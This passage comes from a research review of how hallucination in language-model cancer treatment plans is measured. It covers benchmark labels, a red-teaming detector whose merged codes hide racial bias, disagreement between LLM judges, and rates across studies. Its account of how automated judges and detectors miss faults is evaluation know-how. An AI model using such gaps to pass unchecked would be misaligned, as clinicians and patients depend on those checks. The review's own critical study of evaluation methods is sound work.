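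The team also gave the cases to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, in eight set-ups. The set-ups correctly labelled 92% to 100% of the hallucinated variants as unsupported. But they mislabelled 83.3% to 100% of the 60 "partially supported" cases, although the instructions defined that label. The most accurate set-up labelled 31 of these cases supported and 29 unsupported. In these cases, a doctor using it would get either no warning about a frail patient or a rejection of a suitable drug.

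The overall safety score did not reflect this failure. That set-up scored 90.1 out of 100, close to the rule-based program's 92.4, because the score gave credit for any label other than "supported" in these cases. The rule-based program missed the "partially supported" label in only 6.7% of cases and chose the correct label in 91.2% of all cases.

The program had an advantage because its rules and the benchmark's labels came from the same design and used the same evidence. When the team removed five of the 15 molecular profiles from the program's database, accuracy on the affected cases fell to 47.9%. The program mostly reclassified sound recommendations as lacking information. These errors are safe but would create extra work for oncologists.

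Two oncologists labelled 50 of the cases without seeing the answers. One agreed with the benchmark on all 50. The other agreed on 34, for a kappa of 0.553 with both the benchmark and the first oncologist. The oncologists rarely disagreed about clear errors, agreeing on 19 of the 20 unsupported cases. In seven of their 16 disagreements, the first oncologist followed the written definition and said information was missing, while the second considered the molecular evidence sufficient. Three others were about crizotinib, an approved drug that may no longer be the best choice for tumours with a ROS1 gene fusion. Two were about whether a frail patient could tolerate a particular drug.

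### Demographic bias filed under hallucination

Pan and colleagues built a red-teaming system, which tests a model by trying to make it fail. Its hallucination detector has seven language-model checkers and a coordinator that selects which to use. The first six check for false medical facts, bad citations, faulty reasoning, changes to the patient's details, unsafe advice and ignored instructions. The seventh, the "Hallucination Scout", checks for confusion of sex with gender (code 7A), demographic or racial bias (7B) and any other hallucination (7C).

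Suppose a plan calculates a carboplatin dose with the old race multiplier for kidney function. The Scout's instructions list this kind of adjustment as an example of 7B. The coordinator drops the letter when it merges the findings, so the plan gets a 7, the same code as an answer that mentions a nonexistent disease. The letter remains in a detailed log, but the merged result doesn't show that the error involved race.

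The merging makes it impossible to tell from the final codes whether a model became less biased or only invented fewer facts. The two faults also have different consequences, because an invented finding could affect any patient, while the multiplier changes the dose only for Black patients. The coordinator has to run the Scout only when the other checkers find nothing, so a plan with a bad citation and a racially biased dose could fail for the citation without being checked for bias.

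The detector checks one answer at a time, but Pan and colleagues also use a paired test that changes the patient's details in 415 multiple-choice questions. Changing the patient's identity altered 24.0% of answers, about the same as changing emotional tone (24.1%) or language and style (23.9%), so much of the identity effect may be general sensitivity to wording. Adding a sentence such as a senior colleague's opinion had the largest effect, altering 81.1% of answers. The team counts all of these altered answers as bias, so its combined rate of over 80% is a poor measure of unequal treatment of different groups.

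### Results that change with the judge

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of judge model affects the results. Three small open models answered mental health questions from simulated patients whose gender, race and writing style varied. Three judges, also small open models, checked each answer for hallucinations and omissions and recorded whether it recommended home care, a clinic visit, or a test or specialist.

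The judges' average kappa for the care recommendations was only 0.118. For tests and specialists, two of the judges agreed on 97.6% of answers but had a kappa of 0, because both almost always answered "no" and they didn't agree on the exceptions. The number of hallucinations found depended on which model answered and which one judged.

Two judges' assessments of the same answers led to opposite conclusions, both statistically significant. Patients who wrote with few details were told to visit a clinic more often than patients who wrote carefully according to one judge, and less often according to the other. A team with only one judge could have published either result, and a larger sample would have made that result look more certain. Differences by gender and race in the care recommendations were not significant.

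These judges were weak by current standards, and stronger ones can agree well with each other. When Pan and colleagues replaced their GPT judge with a Claude one, the two had a kappa of 0.905 on breaches of privacy. On hallucination, though, the GPT-based detector had a kappa of 0.638 with physicians' verdicts and the Claude-based one only 0.369. Judges can also share a bias, which using several won't correct. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLM judges favoured longer answers and their own output.

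### How much agreement with clinicians proves

An automated judge's agreement with clinicians is hard to interpret if the clinicians disagree with one another. In the lung cancer study, a program that reproduced the benchmark's labels exactly would have a kappa of 1 with one oncologist and 0.553 with the other, so a team that recruited only the first would report perfect agreement.

Many teams can't measure agreement between clinicians because they recruit only one. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a single clinician checked several LLM judges, and each had a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.96. The judges had narrow tasks, such as finding where a diagnosis appeared in a list, so a second clinician would probably have agreed with the first. It would be much less safe to assume that clinicians would agree on whether a treatment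 plan is appropriate.

The sample must also contain enough faults to test whether a program can detect them. A program that never flagged anything would have agreed with 90% of the Erlangen oncologists' answers about hallucination. If a plan counted as faulty only when two oncologists flagged it, the same program would have been right about all 60 plans.

If a judge catches all of *n* faults, the 95% lower limit on its true catch rate is 0.05^(1/*n*). That is 22% for two faults, 72% for nine and 90% for 29. If one plan in ten contains a hallucination, a team needs to review about 290 plans line by line to find 29, which takes roughly 460 hours.

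False alarms matter too. Pan and colleagues' detector was right 81.9% of the time on 260 answers, about half of which contained hallucinations. It caught 83% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged about 20% of the good ones. Suppose a hospital used it on 1,000 treatment plans, 50 of them with a hallucination. It would flag about 42 of the 50 and 190 of the other 950, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. The apparent hallucination rate would be 23% instead of 5%. The hospital could correct the rate with the formula

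true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of faulty plans that the detector flags and specificity is the share of good plans that it passes. This works only if both are the same for the hospital's plans as in the original test, which is doubtful. The faulty answers in that test came from prompts chosen to cause hallucinations, and the good ones were near-ideal answers that physicians had vetted, so the two groups were probably easier to tell apart than real plans.

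Planting errors in treatment plans can test an automated judge without relying on clinicians' opinions, just as it can measure what a review panel misses. The judge could even do better than the clinicians. The method doesn't work for questions with no single right answer, such as whether to treat or monitor a low-risk prostate cancer.

Clinicians can also agree with each other and be wrong. An automated judge that failed to flag Med-PaLM 2's myth about skin thickness would have matched four of the five physicians who rated the answer. To test whether a judge detects demographic bias, a team could plant known inequalities in pairs of plans, for example by removing the one-week course of radiation from the Black woman's plan. The team could also include unaltered pairs to measure false alarms.

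## Hallucination rates reported in cancer care

Published hallucination rates for language models in cancer care range from about 1% to 85%. The best-known figure comes from *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (Chen, Kann and colleagues, 2023), which tested an early version of ChatGPT. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (Zhai, Bar and colleagues, 2025) compared five systems on questions about multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?* (Seah, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) checked lists of side effects. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* used four models to analyse the causes of safety incidents in radiotherapy. The table also includes the Erlangen, sarcoma and AMIE studies.

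| Study | Date | Model | Task | What counted | Raters | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Treatments for 26 diagnoses | Treatment absent from the guideline | 3 oncologists, majority vote | Answer (104) | 12.5% |
| Palepu and colleagues | 2024 | AMIE | Breast cancer plans | Rater's judgement | 5 breast cancer specialists | Rating (50 cases) | 3% |
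| Dinc and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-5 | Radiation oncology plans | Rater's judgement | 4 radiation oncologists | Rating (240) | 10% |
| Zhai and colleagues | 2025 | Five systems | Myeloma questions | Fabricated information | 3 haematologist-oncologists | Rating (150 per system) | 3.3–10% |
| Dehdab and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-4o | Sarcoma recommendations | Clinical fact absent from the input | 2 sarcoma experts | Recommendation (138) | 1.4% |
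| Seah and colleagues | 2026 | Seven models | Side effects of breast radiation | Side effect not on the clinicians' list | o4-mini, a language model | Side effect | 19–85% |
| *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* | 2025 or later | Four models | Analysis of safety incidents | Fabricated or inaccurate information | Experts | Case | 11–61% |

GPT-5's rate of 10% becomes 40% or 0% under other consensus thresholds, and several other rates in the table are just as sensitive to how the team counted.

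### The 12.5% rate from 2023

Chen and colleagues wrote 26 short descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancers, some of which gave the extent of the disease. They put each description into four differently worded questions and entered the resulting 104 prompts into ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. The prompts gave no patient details, such as age, test results or other illnesses.

Three oncologists from a panel of four compared each answer with the NCCN guidelines for 2021, the year the model's training data ended. The majority verdict counted, and if all three differed, the fourth oncologist decided. All 102 answers that recommended treatment included at least one option from the guidelines, but 35 (34.3%) also included at least one that did not agree with them.

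The hallucination rate is a stricter count, covering only answers that recommended something that was not part of any recommended treatment. This happened in 13 of the 104 answers. Most of the hallucinations were targeted drugs, immunotherapy or local treatments for advanced cancer. They were mostly real treatments recommended for the wrong situation. The sarcoma study counted only invented facts about the patient. That method would have found no hallucinations here, because there was no patient.

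The oncologists also looked for the hallucinated treatments from the 13 answers in the guidelines current in early 2023, in case the 2021 edition was out of date, but none had been added.

The wording of the question may have mattered. When the question asked for a treatment "according to NCCN", 1 of 26 answers contained a hallucination, compared with 6 of 26 when it asked "What is the treatment for" the disease. If the answers were independent, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 10% of the time, so the evidence for an effect is weak. But a team using only one of these wordings would have reported either 3.8% or 23.1% for the same model.

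All three oncologists agreed on only 61.9% of scores across the form's five questions. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to unclear answers, for example when ChatGPT listed several treatments without explaining which to combine.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the 12.5% figure is now mainly of historical interest. It is still a useful example of a guideline test with a published rule, which many later studies lack.

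### Five systems and 50 myeloma questions

Zhai and colleagues tested five systems on 50 scenarios about the diagnosis and treatment of myeloma. Three were general models from 2024. The fourth, Myelo, is a chatbot from the International Myeloma Foundation that uses retrieval. The fifth, HopeAI, is an agent that gathers clinical trial results and combines them statistically. Three haematologist-oncologists rated every answer without knowing which system wrote it, and marked whether it contained fabricated information.

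The published rates are averages over 150 ratings per system, as in the Erlangen study. The paper also gives the share of answers on which the three raters disagreed, so readers can work out how many raters flagged each answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 15 flags and the raters disagreed on 15 of its answers, so each of those answers must have had exactly one flag.

| System | Ratings with a flag | Answers flagged by anyone | Answers flagged by two or more |
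|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 3.3% | 8% | 2% |
| HopeAI | 5.3% | 14% | 2% |
| Myelo | 5.3% | 14% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.0% | 24% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 30% | 0% |

Claude and Gemini have the worst rates in the first two columns and the best in the last. No answer from any system had three flags. The last column depends on only three answers in total, so it can't show that Claude and Gemini were really better, but it shows how little we can conclude from the published order of the systems.

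The paper calls the hallucination verdicts "highly concordant" because Gwet's AC1 was 0.86. The counts in the table reproduce that coefficient, which supports the way they are read here, but Fleiss' kappa for the same counts is almost exactly 0. Colleagues had 96 chances to agree with the 48 flags and did so 6 times, or about 6%. The raters flagged 6.4% of answers overall, so a colleague's flag made a second flag no more likely. This is nearly the same result as in Erlangen, although the panel, disease and models were different.

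The raters' comments describe more serious errors. Four of the five systems recommended belantamab mafodotin, which its maker had withdrawn from the market. All except Gemini recommended newer drugs for patients who had not yet had as many earlier treatments as US approval required. A guideline test would count many of these errors as hallucinations, but a test for fabricated information might not, because the drugs exist. The raters considered only 2.7% to 25.3% of answers ready to use without editing, although 90% or more were not flagged for hallucination.

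Two of the eight authors, Will Ma and En Xie, work for HopeAI and own shares in it. Another, Merav Bar, works for Bristol Myers Squibb, which sells myeloma drugs. The paper states that the raters had no financial relationship with HopeAI and that outside statisticians analysed the data. HopeAI scored best for accuracy, with 82.0% of its ratings in the top two categories compared with 64.7% for o1-preview, but it did not have the lowest hallucination rate. The financial interest is therefore a stronger reason to want the accuracy result replicated than the hallucination result.

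The description of the test is also inconsistent. It dates all the answers to June 2024 but gives September 2024 as the release date of o1-preview. It describes the general models as relying only on what they learned in training, but also as having live web search. If they could search, the study didn't compare models with and without access to outside sources.

### Side effects checked against a clinicians' list

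Treatment plans usually warn of side effects, which are easier to check than the choice of treatment. Seah and colleagues, who include one of the oncologists behind the 2023 ChatGPT study, used 21 profiles of breast cancer patients who had received radiation, most of them taken from the invented cases that Palepu and colleagues had used to test AMIE. A team with more than seven breast radiation oncologists made the reference list from consent forms at two academic medical centres. The list gives the side effects of each kind of radiation, how common they are and whether they appear early or late.

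The researchers measured each model's precision and recall against this list. Subtracting precision from 1 gives the share of side effects named by a model that were not listed for that treatment, which is the study's closest measure to a hallucination rate. When the models wrote freely, this share was 21% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3, 19% for Google's small Gemma 2 9B and 85% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's share was low because it wrote short lists, which missed three-quarters of the side effects.

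The form of the request made a large difference. These are GPT-5.3's results, converted to counts for every 100 side effects that apply:

| Request | Named correctly | Missed | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the side effects | 60 | 40 | 16 |
| List 20 to 30 side effects | 58 | 42 | 42 |
| Choose from the clinicians' full list | 87 | 13 | 10 |

When asked for a longer list of side effects, GPT-5.3 found no more of the correct ones and added unsupported ones. The same request lowered precision in all seven models. A doctor who wants to warn a patient thoroughly would do better to give the model a list of side effects to choose from.

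Part of the improvement in the last row is automatic, because a model that can only choose from a list of real side effects of breast radiation cannot invent one. It can still choose the wrong ones, for instance by warning about side effects of lymph node radiation when the patient received radiation only to the breast.

Some of the unsupported side effects were wrong. Several models warned breast cancer patients about bladder inflammation and blood in the urine, which can follow radiation to the pelvis rather than the breast. Others may have been true but missing from the consent forms. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that doctors still find new side effects and disagree about some known ones. The share of unsupported statements is therefore probably higher than the share of false ones.

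The team used OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the seven models tested, to check whether a model's wording matched an entry on the list. They reviewed 30 examples by hand and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. This is reassuring about its ability to match wording, a much narrower task than judging a treatment plan.

The team also ran each profile twice, once with "radiation" alone and once with the treated area added. On average, 53% of the side effects that GPT-5.3 listed for a patient in either run appeared in both. Some difference is appropriate because the treated area affects the risks. Some may also come from GPT-5.3 varying between runs of the same prompt, which the researchers did not measure for this model.

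### What retrieval changes

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* measured the effect of retrieval outside oncology by having one model review the same 213 prescriptions with and without added drug information. Without it, the model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%), most often by giving wrong dosing advice or reporting a drug interaction that the package insert did not mention. With it, the model hallucinated on 10 (4.7%).

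The researchers tested the same prescriptions with and without the added information, so they could count changes in each direction. The model hallucinated only without the information on 33 prescriptions, and only with it on one. Chance could not plausibly explain this difference. Eight of the ten remaining errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in patients taking several drugs, where the model had to combine facts from more than one insert.

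*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* compared chatbots for people with cancer in Japan. The hallucination rate was 39% without retrieval, 18% when the chatbot drew on Google results and 2% when it drew on material from a cancer information service. The version of the underlying model made no clear difference. A chatbot limited to one trusted source will be unable to answer some questions, so its hallucination rate should be read alongside the share of questions it answers.

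A 2026 conference abstract on treatment recommendations supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave 216 tumour-board vignettes to three systems: a model without retrieval, one that retrieved passages from NCCN guidelines, and one that drew on the medical literature. The cases covered leukaemia, breast, gastrointestinal and gynaecological cancers, and metastases in the brain and spinal cord. Two oncologists scored each answer from −1 to +1, giving credit for agreement with the guideline and deducting points for hallucinations.

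Guideline retrieval produced the highest average score and the smallest deductions for hallucination. The most serious failures were in answers about brain metastases and gynaecological cancers, and these answers often read well. The abstract gives no hallucination rate, so the table above doesn't include the study.

The scoring favoured the only system that had the guideline, because agreement with the guideline raised the score. The literature system may sometimes have lost points for a recommendation that a recent trial supported but the guideline did not yet include. The smaller deductions for hallucination are better evidence that retrieval helped, provided that the oncologists did not count every departure from the guideline as a hallucination.

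A team can also skip the search step and give the model the whole guideline. *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making* (2026), an article from ASCO AI in Oncology, describes a test of GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 35 vignettes about care after surgery for cancer of the womb lining. Two gynaecological oncologists in Rome invented the vignettes. On 12 of them, no model gave a fully correct answer. The researchers then retested the models on those 12 with the European guideline supplied.

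With the guideline, the number of major safety issues in the 12 answers fell from 8 to 0 for Gemini and from 10 to 4 for Claude, but stayed at 5 for ChatGPT. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because the team retested only cases that had gone badly, and such cases tend to go better on a second run. Rerunning the 12 vignettes without the guideline would have measured this effect.

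In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, the researchers attached guidelines as PDF files to ordinary chats, which the paper distinguishes from retrieval. They didn't split the files into passages, index them or record which passage the model used, so if an answer is wrong, a reviewer can't tell whether the model missed the right page or misread it. They did supply the guideline from the year of each patient's diagnosis.

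### What the choice of model changes

Newer models generally recommend better treatment. *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification* tested four OpenAI models on 106 patients with liver cancer and compared their suggestions with the tumour board's decisions. With one of two prompts, 30.2% of GPT-4's suggestions were incorrect, compared with 9.4% for o1, 10.4% for o3 and 13.2% for GPT-5.4. The patients, prompt and standard were the same, so the gap between GPT-4 and the later models can be attributed to the models. The differences among the three later models are too small to rank them.

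These are rates of wrong treatment, and hallucination rates may follow a different trend. In the radiotherapy incident study, o3 gave fabricated or inaccurate information in 61% of cases, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4o, 29% for Grok 3 and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference between o3 and GPT-4o was only just significant (p = 0.047), but it suggests that newer models do not always hallucinate less. In the liver study, o3 also gave the highest share of correct suggestions, at 84.0%.

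The difference between the tasks may explain the contrast. Suggesting a treatment for liver cancer is a choice among a few established options. To analyze why an incident happened, the model has to propose causes, usually from an incomplete report, and a model that reasons at length has more chances to make up the missing details. The available results don't test this explanation. A test would require giving o3 both tasks and using the same definition of hallucination for each.

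### Why rates from different studies cannot be ranked

GPT-4o has a hallucination rate of 1.4% in the sarcoma study and 32% in the incident study. These rates are not directly comparable. The sarcoma experts counted clinical facts that were absent from a referral letter, while the incident study used a more open-ended task and counted anything fabricated or inaccurate.

The hallucination rates of 12.5% for GPT-3.5 and 10% for GPT-5 are not a reliable measure of progress over more than two years of development, because the tasks and counting rules differed. GPT-3.5 answered one-line questions about a disease, and a majority of three oncologists had to agree on each hallucination. GPT-5 wrote whole plans for real patients with complicated cancers, and every flag counted towards the 10%.

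Combining studies in a meta-analysis does not remove these differences. Suppose a researcher pooled the 13 hallucinations in Chen and colleagues' 104 answers with the 2 in the 138 sarcoma recommendations. The pooled rate would be 15 out of 242, or 6.2%, which describes neither model and neither task. Meta-analyses report a statistic for this problem,

I² = (Q − df) / Q

where Q measures how far the studies' results differ from one another and df is the number of studies minus one. I² estimates the share of the variation that chance does not explain. For these two studies, Q is about 12.5, so I² is (12.5 − 1) / 12.5, or 92%. Almost all of the difference comes from something other than luck, and the statistic can't identify whether that is the model, the task or the definition.

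Yoon, Lyu and colleagues, in *Navigating artificial intelligence (AI) accuracy*, attempted a meta-analysis of how often models hallucinate in answers to oncology questions. A pooled rate can serve as a warning that hallucination is common, but a hospital can't use it to predict errors in its own treatment plans. Heydari and Alavi decided against pooling in their review because the models, settings, outcome measures and definitions differed too much.

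Other oncology reviews have pooled accuracy instead. Hao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making*, found an average accuracy of 76.2% across 56 studies. The remaining 23.8% is not a hallucination rate, because a model can answer wrongly without inventing anything or support a correct answer with an invented reason. *Large language model use in clinical oncology*, a meta-analysis of 34 studies, found large differences in performance and attributed them partly to the studies' methods and scoring criteria.

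Hallucination rates are safer to compare within one study, provided only one thing changes. The prescription study changed the information supplied, the liver study changed the model, and the side-effect study changed the request. The myeloma study used the same questions and raters for every model, but Myelo and HopeAI differ from the general models in underlying model, instructions and sources, so their rates can't show whether retrieval reduced hallucination.

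### The newest models with published results

GPT-5 is the newest model in the table for which clinicians measured a hallucination rate in treatment plans. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about 16 months before December 2026. The side-effect study tested models up to GPT-5.3, but a language model did the checking. The liver study tested models up to GPT-5.4 but measured wrong treatments rather than hallucinations.

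The endometrial cancer team ran its models in March 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were fast, light versions, and stronger ones were already available. By December, the leading public models were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, so the tested models were more than eight months and at least one numbered generation behind.

That study measured major safety issues, meaning recommendations that could plausibly lead to clinically important overtreatment, undertreatment or other inappropriate care. ASCO AI in Oncology reports them in 22.9% of Gemini's answers, 48.6% of ChatGPT's and 54.3% of Claude's. Many of these issues would count as hallucinations under Kim and colleagues' broad definition, but few would under a definition limited to invented patient facts.

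Six of the vignettes deliberately left out a decisive fact. Gemini requested more information in five of them, and ChatGPT and Claude in three each. A model that doesn't detect the gap has to assume something about the patient to reach a recommendation, much as GPT-4o assumed that a sarcoma patient had already had surgery. Vignettes with missing facts are therefore a good way to provoke hallucinations that a complete vignette would prevent.

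Studies in other fields have tested still newer models. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, about a disease in which bone in the hip dies, included ChatGPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro. ChatGPT had the highest observed hallucination rate in both English and Chinese, and Gemini had no hallucinations, but the differences between models were not significant. Each model gave only 36 answers per language, so Gemini's true rate in either language could still be as high as 8%, which would be a serious problem.

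General benchmarks cover new models sooner, but they define "hallucination rate" differently. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a factual quiz called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting.

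If a model answered 70% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 59% would mean that it answered about 18% of all the questions wrongly (0.3 × 0.59). A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100%. AA-Omniscience divides only by the questions a model didn't answer correctly, while the clinical studies divide by all the answers, ratings or side effects, so their rates can't be compared directly. The benchmark still measures a tendency to guess that matters in treatment plans, because a model that guesses when it lacks a fact may also guess at a missing test result.
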